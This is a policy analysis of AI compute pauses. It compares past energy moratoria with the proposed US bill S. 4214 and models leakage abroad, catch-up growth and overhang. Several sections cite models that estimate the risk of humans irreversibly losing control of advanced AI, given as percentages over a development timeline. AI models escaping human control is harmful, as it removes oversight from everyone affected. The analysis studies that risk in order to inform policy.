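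China also banned operation, which gave owners of idle rigs an urgent reason to move or sell them. A halt on new building leaves existing machines earning money where they are, so the leakage is future orders going elsewhere. Such a halt also reduces computing much more slowly than a ban on operation. Ethiopia froze new mining permits in mid-2025, yet its hashrate rose from 17 to 23 EH/s over the following year. That is down from a peak of 27.5 EH/s, and Philpot thinks the freeze is now limiting growth. S. 4214 would be stricter than Ethiopia's freeze but would also let existing data centers keep running.

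Mining rigs can't train AI models, but a mining site's land and electricity supply can be reused for AI. Publicly traded miners have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, and some are converting their sites. A ban on mining could therefore speed up AI by freeing sites that already have power. Similarly, a ban that covered only AI training might leave powered sites free for other AI work.

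China could also have held down mining worldwide by restricting its rig makers. According to *SoK*, the four companies that made most of the world's rigs were all based there. The government banned mining, but Canaan told Reuters that it still permits companies to develop, manufacture and sell the machines. Foreign miners could buy new rigs from Chinese factories as well as used ones from the miners China had shut down.

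## Case histories: how nuclear, oil drilling and coal plant moratoria ended

New York's mining moratorium expired on a fixed date, before the state had finished its study. Other energy moratoria have ended differently or remain in force. California has barred new nuclear plants since 1976 because the United States has no approved way to dispose of their waste. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the federal government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling but lifted it early. China began suspending coal plants in 2016, but developers soon resumed building some of them.

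### California's condition on nuclear waste

In 1976 California's legislature barred new nuclear plants from opening until there was a way to reprocess their spent fuel, which stays radioactive for thousands of years, and a way to dispose of the waste permanently. The disposal rule, the California Public Resources Code's *Section 25524.2* (2019), requires the state's Energy Commission to find that a demonstrated technology for permanent disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The commission then reports to the legislature and waits 100 legislative days, during which either house can reject the finding by majority vote. If the commission reconsiders a rejected finding and reaffirms it, only a new statute can block it.

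California's law bans new nuclear plants until a technology for disposing of their waste has been approved and demonstrated. This is slightly easier to meet than the condition people often describe, that the federal government must open a waste site, because no site has to be in operation. The law exempted four reactors already in the permitting process, two at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre. The Diablo Canyon reactors started up in 1985 and 1987, about a decade after the moratorium began.

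Two utilities, Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison, sued in 1978, arguing that federal atomic energy law overrode the state's. They won in the trial court and lost on appeal, and the US Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). Under the Atomic Energy Act, the federal government has complete control over nuclear safety, while states decide economic questions such as whether they need a plant and what kind to build. California said its purpose was economic, and the Court accepted its explanation: if spent fuel had nowhere to go, a reactor's storage pool might fill up and force the plant to close, which would make nuclear power an unreliable investment.

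A state that banned reactors because it feared radiation would have had a much weaker legal case. If Congress ever gave a federal agency sole authority over AI safety, states that wanted to stop data centers might similarly have to justify doing so by citing concerns about electricity bills and land use.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Court upholds state A-plant bans* reported that California and seven other states had effectively barred new reactors until someone developed better disposal methods. Nobody knew how long that would take. Federal law required the government to start accepting spent fuel by 1998, and Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada for a repository. But the project ran into technical problems, lawsuits, poor management and rising costs, according to the California Assembly Committee on Natural Resources' *AB 1757* (2026), an analysis of a bill to loosen the moratorium.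 The United States still has no licensed repository for commercial spent fuel, so California's Energy Commission has never made the finding required to lift the moratorium.

Neither a utility nor California can license a national repository, although the state's electricity customers have paid billions of dollars toward one. A utility can design a safer reactor or pay for better storage, but that wouldn't meet the condition, so builders can only work toward changing the law.

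It is unclear how many reactors the moratorium prevented. The trial court found that the two utilities would revive their plans for more plants if it struck down the law, so the moratorium probably stopped some projects in its early years. But according to the committee's analysis, nuclear power has not thrived in the many states without restrictions either, because of its cost, financial risk and lack of public acceptance. For much of the past 50 years, few companies wanted to build reactors, which made the moratorium easy to keep.

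### The states that repealed their moratoria

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), a group that promotes advanced reactors, counts 14 states that adopted restrictions on new nuclear plants. The group divides these into outright bans, bans until a federal waste repository exists, requirements for legislative approval, and requirements for a referendum. Six of the 14 states have now repealed their restrictions.

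Wisconsin was the first state to repeal its moratorium on new nuclear plants, in 2016. Its 1983 law had barred new plants until a federal facility could take their spent fuel, and required any new plant to benefit ratepayers. Kevin Petersen, the Republican who sponsored the repeal, said the lack of a federal facility no longer mattered because power plants commonly kept spent fuel in dry storage on site, Nuclear Engineering International reported. He knew of no plans to build a reactor in the state but wanted the option as federal limits on greenhouse gases approached, according to WPR's *Assembly OKs Lifting Moratorium On New Nuclear Power Plants*. A nuclear plant now needs the same finding as any other large power plant, that its design and location are in the public interest, according to a memo from the Wisconsin Legislature.

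Kentucky followed in 2017, Montana in 2021 and West Virginia in 2022. In Illinois, Governor J.B. Pritzker vetoed a repeal in 2023, then agreed later that year to allow reactors of up to 300 MW from 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *US States Continue to Generate Nuclear Legislation* (2025). Nuclear News' *Illinois lifts moratorium on new large nuclear reactors* (2026) reported that he signed a law on January 8, 2026, allowing reactors of any size. The law took effect on June 1. Its sponsor, Bill Cunningham, said that more supply on the grid would help hold down electricity bills, according to CNHI.

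New Jersey's nuclear moratorium was an unintended result of an old permitting law. The state could approve a plant only if the plant used a federally approved method of waste disposal, and none existed. In April 2026 Governor Mikie Sherrill signed a bill that instead requires safe waste storage that complies with federal rules, according to Nuclear News' *New Jersey moves on from de facto nuclear moratorium* (2026). Existing plants already store their waste under federal rules, so a company can meet this standard on its own. Demand for electricity, including from computing, helped end the moratorium. Sherrill said the state needed more energy to bring costs down, and the state's Chamber of Commerce mentioned growing demand from data infrastructure.

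The legislatures of all six states decided, without waiting for a repository, that they no longer needed the restriction or could replace it with an easier one. The concerns behind the original laws remained, but lawmakers had come to care more about electricity prices, emissions and jobs. Supporters of nuclear power built a coalition of utilities, business associations, the nuclear industry, conservative groups and labor unions, according to *Nuking Renewables?* (2026), a report from Brown University's Climate and Development Lab.

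Repealing a moratorium isn't enough to get a reactor built. Executives at PSEG, which operates New Jersey's two nuclear plants, welcomed the state's repeal but cautioned that building new reactors would take more than that, according to Nuclear News' *Gov. Sherrill, PSEG CEO talk N.J. nuclear expansion* (2026). In July the state passed another law to procure at least 1,100 MW of new nuclear power, according to World Nuclear News' *New Jersey launches procurement process for new nuclear* (2026). Ending a compute pause would be very different, because AI companies already have the customers and the money to build.

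### California and the other holdouts in 2026

California came closer to a repeal in 2026 but kept its moratorium. Between 2007 and 2025, six bills to remove or loosen it died in the Assembly's natural resources committee, one of them without a hearing. A seventh, which would have exempted reactors of 20 MW or less, failed there on April 6, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1757* (2026). A committee that blocks every repeal can keep a moratorium in force even if most of the legislature would vote to end it.

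Another bill, AB 2647, would originally have exempted reactors with a federally licensed design from the moratorium. The Sierra Club, the Union of Concerned Scientists and other groups opposed it, and Davis Vanguard (2026) reported in April that the attempt to overturn the moratorium had failed. The final version instead gives the Energy Commission until January 1, 2028, to study whether new reactors could meet the state's needs at a reasonable cost and to recommend changes to the 1976 rules. The Assembly approved it 71 to 1, and the governor signed it on September 30, according to GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026).

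California's lawmakers now worry much less about storing spent fuel than about reaching 100 percent clean electricity by 2045, according to Penn's *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power* (2026). The study could still recommend against new reactors. A study commissioned by Hawaii concluded in December 2025 that the state should keep its moratorium, according to Kaufman's *States Are Lifting Bans On Nuclear Power* (2026). In New York, where the governor wants 5 GW of nuclear power, a state senator was planning to propose a new two-year moratorium, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause*.

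### The deepwater drilling halt of 2010

On April 20, 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and oil flowed from the well for nearly three months. In late May, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered a six-month halt to drilling in water deeper than 500 feet. The order stopped work on 33 wells but allowed platforms already producing oil to continue.

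Companies that supplied the rigs with boats and services sued. On June 22 a federal judge in New Orleans, Martin Feldman, blocked the order because he thought the government had not justified stopping every deepwater rig after an accident on one. Salazar immediately announced that he would issue a new order, so operators had little reason to restart. The new order, issued on July 12, included a longer explanation and defined the halt by type of equipment instead of water depth. It covered largely the same rigs and was set to expire on November 30.

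The injunction showed that when an agency imposes a moratorium under general powers, courts can review whether it had adequate reasons. An order rushed out after a disaster may lack them. A moratorium enacted by Congress, such as the one in S. 4214, would not face that test, although owners could still bring constitutional claims.

Salazar lifted the moratorium on October 12, seven weeks early, after the department had issued new safety rules on well design, blowout preventers and workplace practices. Drilling did not resume at once because each operator also had to show that it could contain a blowout on the seabed, and no company had the equipment ready. Oil companies formed groups to build and share it. On February 28, 2011, nine months after imposing the moratorium and four and a half months after lifting it, the department approved the first deepwater well of the kind it had stopped.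 Earlier that month Feldman had ordered officials to decide on several delayed applications, so the order may have sped up the first permits.

*Resolved*, a guide for student debaters, presents the episode as the standard example of a temporary pause that becomes a political battle over permanence. The lawsuits did go on for years, but the moratorium itself ended before its deadline. A de facto moratorium followed because the new requirements, though achievable, took companies time to meet.

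Deepwater rigs can be moved, and other countries wanted them. Some left for Egypt and West Africa within months, but a federal review in September 2010 found that only 5 of the 46 rigs in the deepwater Gulf before the spill had gone. Industry groups later put the number at about ten. Many rigs were under long contracts, and moving one takes weeks and is expensive, so most operators had reason to wait out a halt that was due to end soon. An AI company with chips on order might also wait out a short pause.

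### China's suspended coal plants

China had too many coal plants in 2016, and the average plant ran less than half the time. The central government had let provinces approve new plants since late 2014, and the provinces had issued a large number of permits, partly because construction raised local output and employment.

In the spring of 2016, China's central government told 13 provinces to stop approving most new coal plants until the end of 2017, and told 15 to delay construction of plants they had already approved. In January 2017 it suspended more than 100 projects totaling about 120 GW, including dozens that developers had already started building. Officials described many of the projects as postponed, not canceled. A national limit of 1,100 GW on coal power was to apply until 2020.

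In 2018 CoalSwarm, a research group now called Global Energy Monitor, compared the official lists with satellite images. It found 46.7 GW of new or restarted construction and concluded that many supposedly suspended plants were going ahead. In all, it counted 259 GW of coal capacity under development in China, about as much as the American coal fleet. The images showed buildings, cooling towers and equipment, which made them better evidence than government announcements, but they couldn't show whether a local government had ignored the suspension or the central government had quietly allowed an exception.

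China's suspension had no clear end date. The government loosened its restrictions province by province starting in 2018, and approvals then rose sharply. According to Global Energy Monitor and the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, China permitted 106 GW of new coal power in 2022, more than four times as much as in 2021, and 114 GW in 2023. Developers began building about 95 GW in 2024, the most since 2015.

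The suspension probably didn't cause most of that surge. Power shortages in 2021 and a drought that cut hydropower in 2022 made officials anxious about supply, and they turned to coal. But suspended projects were easy to revive because they still had sites, permits and sometimes half-finished buildings.

A compute pause that froze construction midway would leave similar sites behind. S. 4214 would stop work on half-built data centers, but it doesn't require owners to dismantle them or give up their land and grid connections. Satellite images exposed the construction in China, but they would be much less useful for checking whether an operator had put new chips in an old building.

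### How four kinds of ending affected the length

The table treats the 2010 drilling order and the permit delay after it as separate restrictions, because different conditions ended them.

| What ends the halt | Example | Length |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Deepwater drilling order, set for six months | About four and a half months |
| A standard that builders can meet | Proof that a company can contain a deepwater blowout | About four and a half months more |
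| An outside event | Approved disposal of nuclear waste, in California | 50 years so far |
| A political vote | Repeal of nuclear moratoria in Wisconsin and New Jersey | 33 years and about 50 years |

The Wisconsin and New Jersey moratoria were meant to end when outside conditions were met, and they ended by vote only because nobody had met those conditions. In practice, if nobody can meet a moratorium's conditions, its opponents have to win a repeal vote. They need a legislative majority, the governor's signature and the consent of any committee that can block the bill, while supporters only have to prevent the repeal.

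These examples can't isolate the effect of the condition for lifting each moratorium, because the industries differed so much. Oil companies were paying around half a million dollars a day for some idle rigs, so they had a strong reason to press for a quick end, while few utilities were trying to build reactors. A nuclear moratorium with a two-year limit might have been renewed for decades with little resistance, and an indefinite drilling halt might have ended within a year. A compute pause would probably face pressure more like that on oil drilling than that on nuclear power.

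Each condition for ending a moratorium can fail in its own way. A fixed end date can arrive before anyone has solved the problem. Requiring builders to meet a standard helps if the standard measures the actual danger, but otherwise they may meet it without reducing that danger. A moratorium that depends on an outside event can last long after the original concern has faded. People voting on whether to end a moratorium may respond to new evidence, but also to higher electricity bills. Singapore mostly avoided these problems by replacing its freeze with a quota, though a quota still lets capacity grow.

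A condition for lifting a moratorium matters only while someone enforces the moratorium. In China, provincial officials wanted the plants and had little reason to stop their construction.

### How S. 4214 would end

Congress would have to vote to end the moratorium in S. 4214, and under the Senate text a single law could both supply the safeguards and lift it. *Resolved* describes the result as something between a multi-year pause and a conditional ban. That description is reasonable if Congress is deadlocked, because a repeal would have to pass both chambers, normally with 60 Senate votes to end debate, and then be signed by the president or survive a veto.

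A developer could meet several of the safeguards at a particular site by paying for its own power supply, hiring union workers, refusing subsidies and accepting a vote by local residents. Under S. 4214 it still couldn't build until the moratorium ended for everyone. Congress could instead make these requirements conditions of a permit, as New Jersey did with waste storage, and let any project that met them go ahead. Supporters who want to slow AI would gain little from that, since large AI companies could afford to comply and might be building again within a year.

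The safeguard most directly related to AI safety is federal approval of AI products before release. Congress could create an agency to do this in a single law, but the agency would need staff and tests that work, and the bill doesn't require a record of successful reviews before the moratorium ends. Preventing job losses from AI is harder, and no law can guarantee it, so a strict reading could make this condition as difficult to meet as California's. A later Congress would probably drop the condition, as the nuclear states did.

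A majority strong enough to pass S. 4214 might also be able to pass the safeguards soon afterward, and the pause could then be short. If that majority lost the next election, the moratorium could outlast its political support. Neither outcome is close, because the bill's published history shows no Senate action since it was referred to committee in March 2026.

### Scientific consensus and public support as tests

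The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* would keep its prohibition until there was "broad scientific consensus" on safety and "strong public buy-in". The scientific condition resembles California's requirement for a demonstrated nuclear waste disposal technology, since both depend on solving a hard technical problem. AI companies could do more to meet their condition than a utility could do to get a waste repository built, because they can fund safety research, publish the results and let outsiders test their methods, though they can't compel other scientists to agree.

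California's law also names the body that must make the finding and gives the legislature a deadline for rejecting it. The statement specifies neither. If governments polled 1,000 AI researchers and 80 percent thought superintelligence could be built safely, supporters of lifting the prohibition would call that a broad consensus. Opponents would reply that 200 experts still expected a disaster, and the statement would not settle the argument. A treaty or law based on it would need to specify who counts as an expert, what share must agree and how often to ask them. Otherwise the government in power would decide whether there was a consensus, and it could lift the prohibition early under commercial or military pressure, or never lift it at all.

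Some nuclear laws have a version of the public test. Massachusetts requires approval in a statewide vote, among other conditions, according to the US Department of Energy. A referendum is a clearer requirement than "strong buy-in", which might mean a referendum, a series of polls or a vote in parliament. A global prohibition would also have to specify which countries' publics need to agree.

Public support can also grow for reasons unrelated to safety. Californian politicians have become more supportive of nuclear power because of climate change, even though spent fuel is still stored at the reactors. People could come to favor superintelligence because they expected cheap medicine or feared a rival country, even if researchers had made no progress in controlling it. The statement requires both tests to be met, so public support alone would not be enough. But legislators could vote to remove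 one of the tests.

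## Models: leakage and catch-up growth after a pause

The lasting effect of a pause on the world's compute depends on leakage and catch-up growth. Leakage is the capacity that companies build elsewhere because of the pause, which stays there after it ends. Catch-up growth is how quickly compute then returns to the level it would have reached without the pause. None of the past moratoria applied to an industry growing as fast as AI computing across a country as large as the United States, so estimates for a national compute pause have to rely partly on models.

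### How to calculate leakage

Let B be the capacity that a pause blocks, A the extra capacity that companies build abroad because of the pause, and E the extra capacity they build at exempt sites at home. Then:

Leakage rate = (A + E) ÷ B

Net reduction = B − A − E

Suppose a country blocks 10 GW, and companies respond by building 6 GW abroad and 1 GW at exempt sites at home. The leakage rate is 7 ÷ 10, or 70 percent, and the world ends up with 3 GW less than it would have had. A measure of foreign leakage alone could subtract the exempt gigawatt from the blocked total first, giving 6 ÷ 9, or 67 percent, but the net reduction is still 3 GW.

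A and E include only building that the pause caused. If companies would have built 2 of the 6 GW abroad anyway, the leakage rate falls to 50 percent and the net reduction rises to 5 GW. This is why the estimates for Johor range from 20 to 85 percent.

The net reduction can also change over time. If the foreign sites open a year later than the blocked ones would have, the net reduction is 9 GW in the first year and 3 GW after that. In Bitcoin mining, leakage was at most about 40 percent after three months and probably around 100 percent after a year.

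A late start also lets the foreign sites use newer chips. OpenAI's compute per unit of power has risen by about a third a year. At that rate, 6 GW of chips that are one year newer would provide as much compute as 8 GW of the older ones. The leakage rate in the example would be 90 percent if measured in compute instead of power.

Leakage tends to be higher when a pause covers a small area, when it lasts long enough to make moving worthwhile, and when the work can run far from its users. It also depends on which input is scarcest. If chip factories limit the world's compute and other countries have spare powered sites, the chips a pausing country turns away will go to those sites, and leakage will approach 100 percent. If powered sites are scarce everywhere, companies will already have plans to fill the foreign ones, so there will be no site for many of the chips.

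### How much spare power other countries have

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, estimated how many data centers could move to regions with spare power. They studied full grids, not moratoria, but a developer who can't get a grid connection faces much the same choice as one who can't get a permit. Their model covers 149 countries and includes power lines, gas pipelines, fiber-optic cables, water and land. It places the data centers due by 2030 wherever cost and delay together are lowest, under 36 combinations of AI demand and climate policy.

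If countries only expanded their own power systems, 10 to 15 percent of the world's data center capacity would still face connection delays in 2030. Moving the data centers could bring more than 95 percent of that delayed capacity into service. Nearly 90 percent of the relocated capacity would come from the United States and Europe. In the scenario with the slowest AI growth, Canada would receive 47 percent of it and Norway 18 percent.

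Moving would also save money. In the same scenario, construction excluding the computers would cost $9.60 per watt, compared with $17.70 for data centers that stayed and generated their own power. The saving is about $8 billion per gigawatt, so for developers unwilling to wait, moving may be cheaper than staying.

Distance from users is a weak constraint. The model requires most services to respond within 100 milliseconds, which means a data center could be about 7,900 kilometers from its users under the model's assumptions about fiber and processing times. Tightening the limit to 50 milliseconds cuts that distance to about 3,750 kilometers, but the share of delayed capacity that remains stuck rises by only about 3 percent. At that range, data centers in much of Canada could still serve American cities, and data centers in Norway could serve Germany. Qu and colleagues also assume that a quarter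 of AI work, which could include large training runs, can move anywhere regardless of response time.

The result depends above all on open borders. In the model, data flows freely between countries, chips can go anywhere, and companies can build data centers in any country that passes a financial risk test. The model also leaves out data and energy security, and it assumes that undersea cables have enough capacity, although Qu and colleagues found that a few could fill up. It places all the sites together to minimize total cost, while real companies compete for them. The 95 percent figure therefore describes what might be technically possible and is not a forecast of leakage.

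A national pause in the United States would also displace much more capacity than the grid delays in the model. SemiAnalysis expected the country to add 38 GW of the more than 50 GW that might be built worldwide in 2027. Suitable foreign sites would fill up. Even in the model, Canada's share of relocated capacity falls to 29 percent when AI demand grows quickly, because good sites become scarcer. Leakage from an American pause would probably start well below 95 percent and rise as other countries built more power plants and data halls.

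### Compute after a one-year halt

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and the total doubles every year. Factories would normally deliver chips with 100 units of compute in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. Governments stop all data center construction for the first year and then lift the halt. The table shows how much compute would be running afterward.

| What happened to the first year's chips | Soon after lifting | End of year 2 | End of year 3 |
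|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Factories made all of them and owners stored them | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| Factories made half and owners stored them | 150 | 350 | 750 |
| Factories made none but kept expanding | 100 | 300 | 700 |
| Factories made none and stopped expanding | 100 | 200 | 400 |

If owners stored all the chips, the pause would have no effect on the amount of compute after the first year, but compute would quadruple between the end of the pause and the end of the second year, instead of doubling. If they stored half the chips, it would grow 3.5-fold. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and at that pace storing all the chips would allow ninefold growth.

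If factories made no chips during the pause but continued to expand, the world would permanently have 100 fewer units. That shortfall equals a year's growth when the pause ends, but only five months' a year later and just over two months' a year after that. Compute stays a full year behind only if the factories also stop expanding.

The table assumes that owners can install stored chips at once. After a halt on construction, many of those chips would have to wait a year or more for new halls. If the rules allowed upgrades, owners could use some of them to replace older chips in existing halls. Even with that delay, a recovery as slow as the one in Montgomery County's housing is unlikely unless demand for AI chips collapses.

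### A model of risk during and after a pause

A quick recovery after a pause could be dangerous or could shorten a dangerous period, and Gan (2026) compares these effects in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the transition from an AI that can fully automate software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, at full speed, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures are judgments from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that median risk estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent.

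The model has two kinds of hazard. State hazard comes from running an existing AI system and grows with every month of use. Step hazard comes from moving to a stronger system and grows with every gain in capability. Their sum over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A 75 percent chance corresponds to an H of about 1.386.

In Gan's main example of catch-up, the lab stops improving its models for a year while its compute keeps doubling every six months, so it has four times as much when it resumes. That growth is somewhat faster than the world's stock grew in 2025, but close to OpenAI's recent pace. Gan also assumes that four times the research compute doubles the speed of research. If the lab pauses at the start, it then covers the whole range of capability in about 11 months instead of 18, and finishes only 5.2 months late.

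To isolate this effect, Gan supposes that safety research achieves nothing. The 12-month pause still changes the risk in two ways:

- The lab keeps its first model in use for an extra year, at a hazard of 0.00235 a month, which adds 0.0282 to H.
- It later spends less time with each of the stronger, more dangerous models, which subtracts 0.201.

The net change of −0.173 lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent. Even if nobody learned anything during the pause, it would still reduce the risk somewhat, because the lab would hurry through the most dangerous levels.

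A later pause works less well because the lab holds a more dangerous model while it waits. A pause that starts at month 12.8 adds as much risk as it removes, and any later pause increases the overall risk. By then, capability has covered only about a third of its range, since most progress comes at the end, but the monthly state hazard is already nearly ten times its starting level.

These results would change if compute stopped growing too, as in a complete compute pause. The lab would then resume at its old speed, and an early pause would add 0.0282 with nothing to offset it, assuming safety research achieved nothing. The result also requires stronger AI models to be much more dangerous than weaker ones. If every AI model were equally dangerous to keep in use, the 5.2 months of extra time would add risk. The analysis also excludes any danger after the final milestone and includes rivals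 only as a deadline.

### Whether moving faster makes each step more dangerous

Gan's calculation assumes that step hazard depends on how far a lab advances, not on how fast. It draws on work by Trammell and Aschenbrenner on technological development in general. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that faster development usually lowers the total risk of catastrophe, because society spends less time at each level of technology and sooner becomes rich enough to sacrifice more for safety. In the 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may be high, provided some risky technology already exists.

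The paper also describes an important exception, which 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes. If the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation, faster growth makes the transition riskier. This is the technical version of the worry about overhang.

The exception could reverse Gan's result. Suppose each step became twice as dangerous when a lab took it twice as fast, with the model's other numbers unchanged. Moving faster after an early 12-month pause would then add about 0.29 to H, more than the net reduction of 0.173. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 78 percent instead of falling to 70. Nobody has measured how the danger varies with speed, so even the direction of the effect is uncertain.

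In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) lists ways a pause could backfire, without estimating how likely each one is. One is that hardware and algorithms keep improving during the pause, and AI advances explosively when it ends, which would be riskier than steadier progress. People would also have missed the chance to learn from living with weaker systems.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* calls compute that an international agreement keeps out of AI development "dry tinder", because it could lead to a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group has therefore proposed "mutually assured compute destruction" for international agreements. It considers this less important for a pause in one country, which would probably last only about a year.

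In Gan's model, what researchers learn during the pause matters much more than overhang. In the version where safety research works, a month of it at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. If the lab used its research compute for safety during a year-long pause and then developed AI at the original pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 15 percent. But Gan chose the 8.3 percent to match the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent. The fall to 15 percent therefore depends on safety research being that productive, which the calculation gives no evidence for.

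The productivity of safety research also affects when to pause. Bostrom favors moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. In Gan's model, an immediate pause is best if safety research is equally productive throughout and its findings stay useful. If its productivity triples by the end and half of the early findings stop being useful, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2.

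The original pace is an important part of the 15 percent figure. With four times as much compute after a year, a lab can follow its planned development path with one eighth of its compute going to research instead of half. Governments could reduce the danger from overhang by limiting the share of compute that goes to capability research after a pause. The rest could go to customers or safety research. Inspectors would have to distinguish these uses, and the AI Futures Project thinks separating safety research from capability research would be very hard for regulators.

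### Pauses on buildings, chips and training

A pause on training probably leaves the largest overhang that companies can use immediately. During the pause, they keep buying chips, opening data centers and serving customers, and they can switch those machines to training on the day it ends. In the example of a stock that doubles every year, they would have 200 units installed and ready to run.

A pause on data center construction leaves chips in storage if chip factories keep running. The chips' owners may have as much computing power as after a training pause, but they have to wait for halls, power and cooling before they can use the stored chips. Sites half-built when the pause began would open first. Existing data centers can continue training models during the pause, so AI would also keep advancing.

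After a pause on chip production, companies might have powered halls but few chips to put in them. Compute could then grow only as fast as the factories delivered chips. This kind of pause leaves the smallest hardware overhang, especially if the factories also stopped expanding. If they had added production lines during the pause, compute would grow faster than before it, as in the fourth row of the table.

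Algorithms can keep improving during all three kinds of pause. At the historical rate that Scher and colleagues cite, a threefold gain each year, 100 units of compute at the end of a one-year pause could do what 300 could at the start. Without the pause there would be 200 units, equivalent to 600 at the start. Hardware and algorithms together would normally produce sixfold growth in a year, so having half as much compute after the pause means a lasting delay of less than five months, even if factories made no chips and stopped expanding during the pause.

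The threefold rate might not hold during a pause. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a chip shortage could slow them down. On the other hand, AI models increasingly help with the research. The AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, even if companies had to use all their compute to serve customers. It also warns that companies might generate training data and save it for later. Gan's model leaves this out, because in it capability does not advance while the lab devotes no compute to research.

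### Why growing compute can weaken an agreement

Overhang can also shorten a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models two rival countries that agree to stop advancing AI but keep adding compute. The weaker one starts six months behind and initially gets 81 percent of its progress by learning from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn from it, so it needs 12 months to catch up. The AI Futures Project also estimates that China would need 12 months to catch up if the United States halted, twice the six months that Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025.

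The follower's extra compute would let it catch up faster if it cheated. After 24 months of a joint pause, a follower that secretly resumed development would need only 5.74 months to reach the leader's frozen level. The leader would have less time to detect this and respond, so both countries would need closer, more expensive monitoring. In Gan's example, the agreement is worth the cost of that monitoring through month 18.9, or through month 31.8 if monitoring cost half as much.

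These dates depend on assumed costs and benefits for each country, so they are not predictions. But the AI Futures Project's own plan for an agreement calls for a five-year pause, which would last far beyond either date. If the countries also stopped adding compute, compute growth would no longer shorten the follower's catch-up time. This is an argument for combining limits on training with limits on chips or data centers.

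## Export control records: whether limits on chips could hold where limits on buildings leak

No government has capped its own AI compute, but since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Those controls are the closest available test of a limit on chips. The test matters because critics of a data center pause say developers can put up the same building almost anywhere, while treaty advocates want to restrict chips, which very few firms can make.

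### The case against a data center pause

Nat Purser, who works on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Senator Sanders's worries about AI but opposes S. 4214. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, Purser calls the bill a "double-bank shot" because it regulates buildings to limit compute and limits compute to slow AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has worked fairly well because weapons programs need rare materials that governments can control. A data center needs land, electricity, cooling, fiber and chips, and many countries can supply all of these except the most advanced chips. Purser points to the building boom around Singapore during its freeze and to a projection that Middle Eastern capacity will grow from 1 to 3.3 GW in five years.

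The Middle East's extra 2.3 GW over five years is about 6 percent of what SemiAnalysis expected the United States to add in 2027 alone.

Purser accepts that the United States has leverage over advanced chips but thinks it is eroding, because long-lasting export controls push China to develop its own chips. Purser therefore thinks the United States shouldn't spend that leverage on pressing other countries to adopt American labor and environmental priorities. Purser also warns that a moratorium led by progressives could turn AI safety into a left-wing cause when it needs support from both parties, though Josh Hawley's later call for a moratorium makes that somewhat less likely.

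Another objection is that construction is only one driver of AI progress. During a pause, companies could keep using their existing data centers, move money from construction into research, and prepare power supplies for when building resumed. A one-year freeze might then delay the most capable models by only a few months, in line with the earlier calculation that combined hardware and algorithms.

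Opponents also argue that a moratorium would send investment to rivals. *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (Depp, 2026) argues from a free-market position that demand for computing persists after a government bans a data center, so the developer builds elsewhere, and the investment and tax revenue go there too. In national politics, the rival is China. PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* reported that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a moratorium to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and that Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed.

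A project that moves from Pennsylvania to Ohio doesn't help China, and an American company can't freely move its best chips to a Chinese site. China would gain mainly by continuing to build while the United States paused, so its gain depends on how many chips it can make, buy or smuggle.

### The case for a pause

Supporters mostly want time and leverage. The bill would slow AI "to give democracy a chance to catch up", according to a copy of the sponsors' announcement on Capitol Releases. The AI Now Institute's *Moratoriums* argues that a national pause would let states, local governments and utility commissions write rules before companies build more.

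AI Now Institute also uses leakage to argue for a wider pause. It cites a project that met resistance in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affects the same people's air and water. It calls this a collective action problem that Congress could solve. Purser draws the opposite conclusion from similar evidence, because projects can also move across national borders. However, AI Now Institute wants a pause with a time limit and a guarantee that federal rules would not override stricter local ones, and S. 4214 offers neither.

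Treaty advocates propose to address leakage across borders through the chip supply chain, which depends on Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. Nvidia can't replace TSMC with another manufacturer. Home builders and ordinary construction firms have no comparable bottleneck, and a developer who meets a moratorium in one county needs only another place with land and power.

Even so, a bottleneck helps enforce export controls only if the firm there knows where its products go. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. A cap on TSMC's total output would avoid this problem, since inspectors could count chips at the factory without tracing each buyer. The American controls are much harder to enforce because they let production continue and try to keep the chips out of one country.

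### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, and it is 90 percent confident the number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

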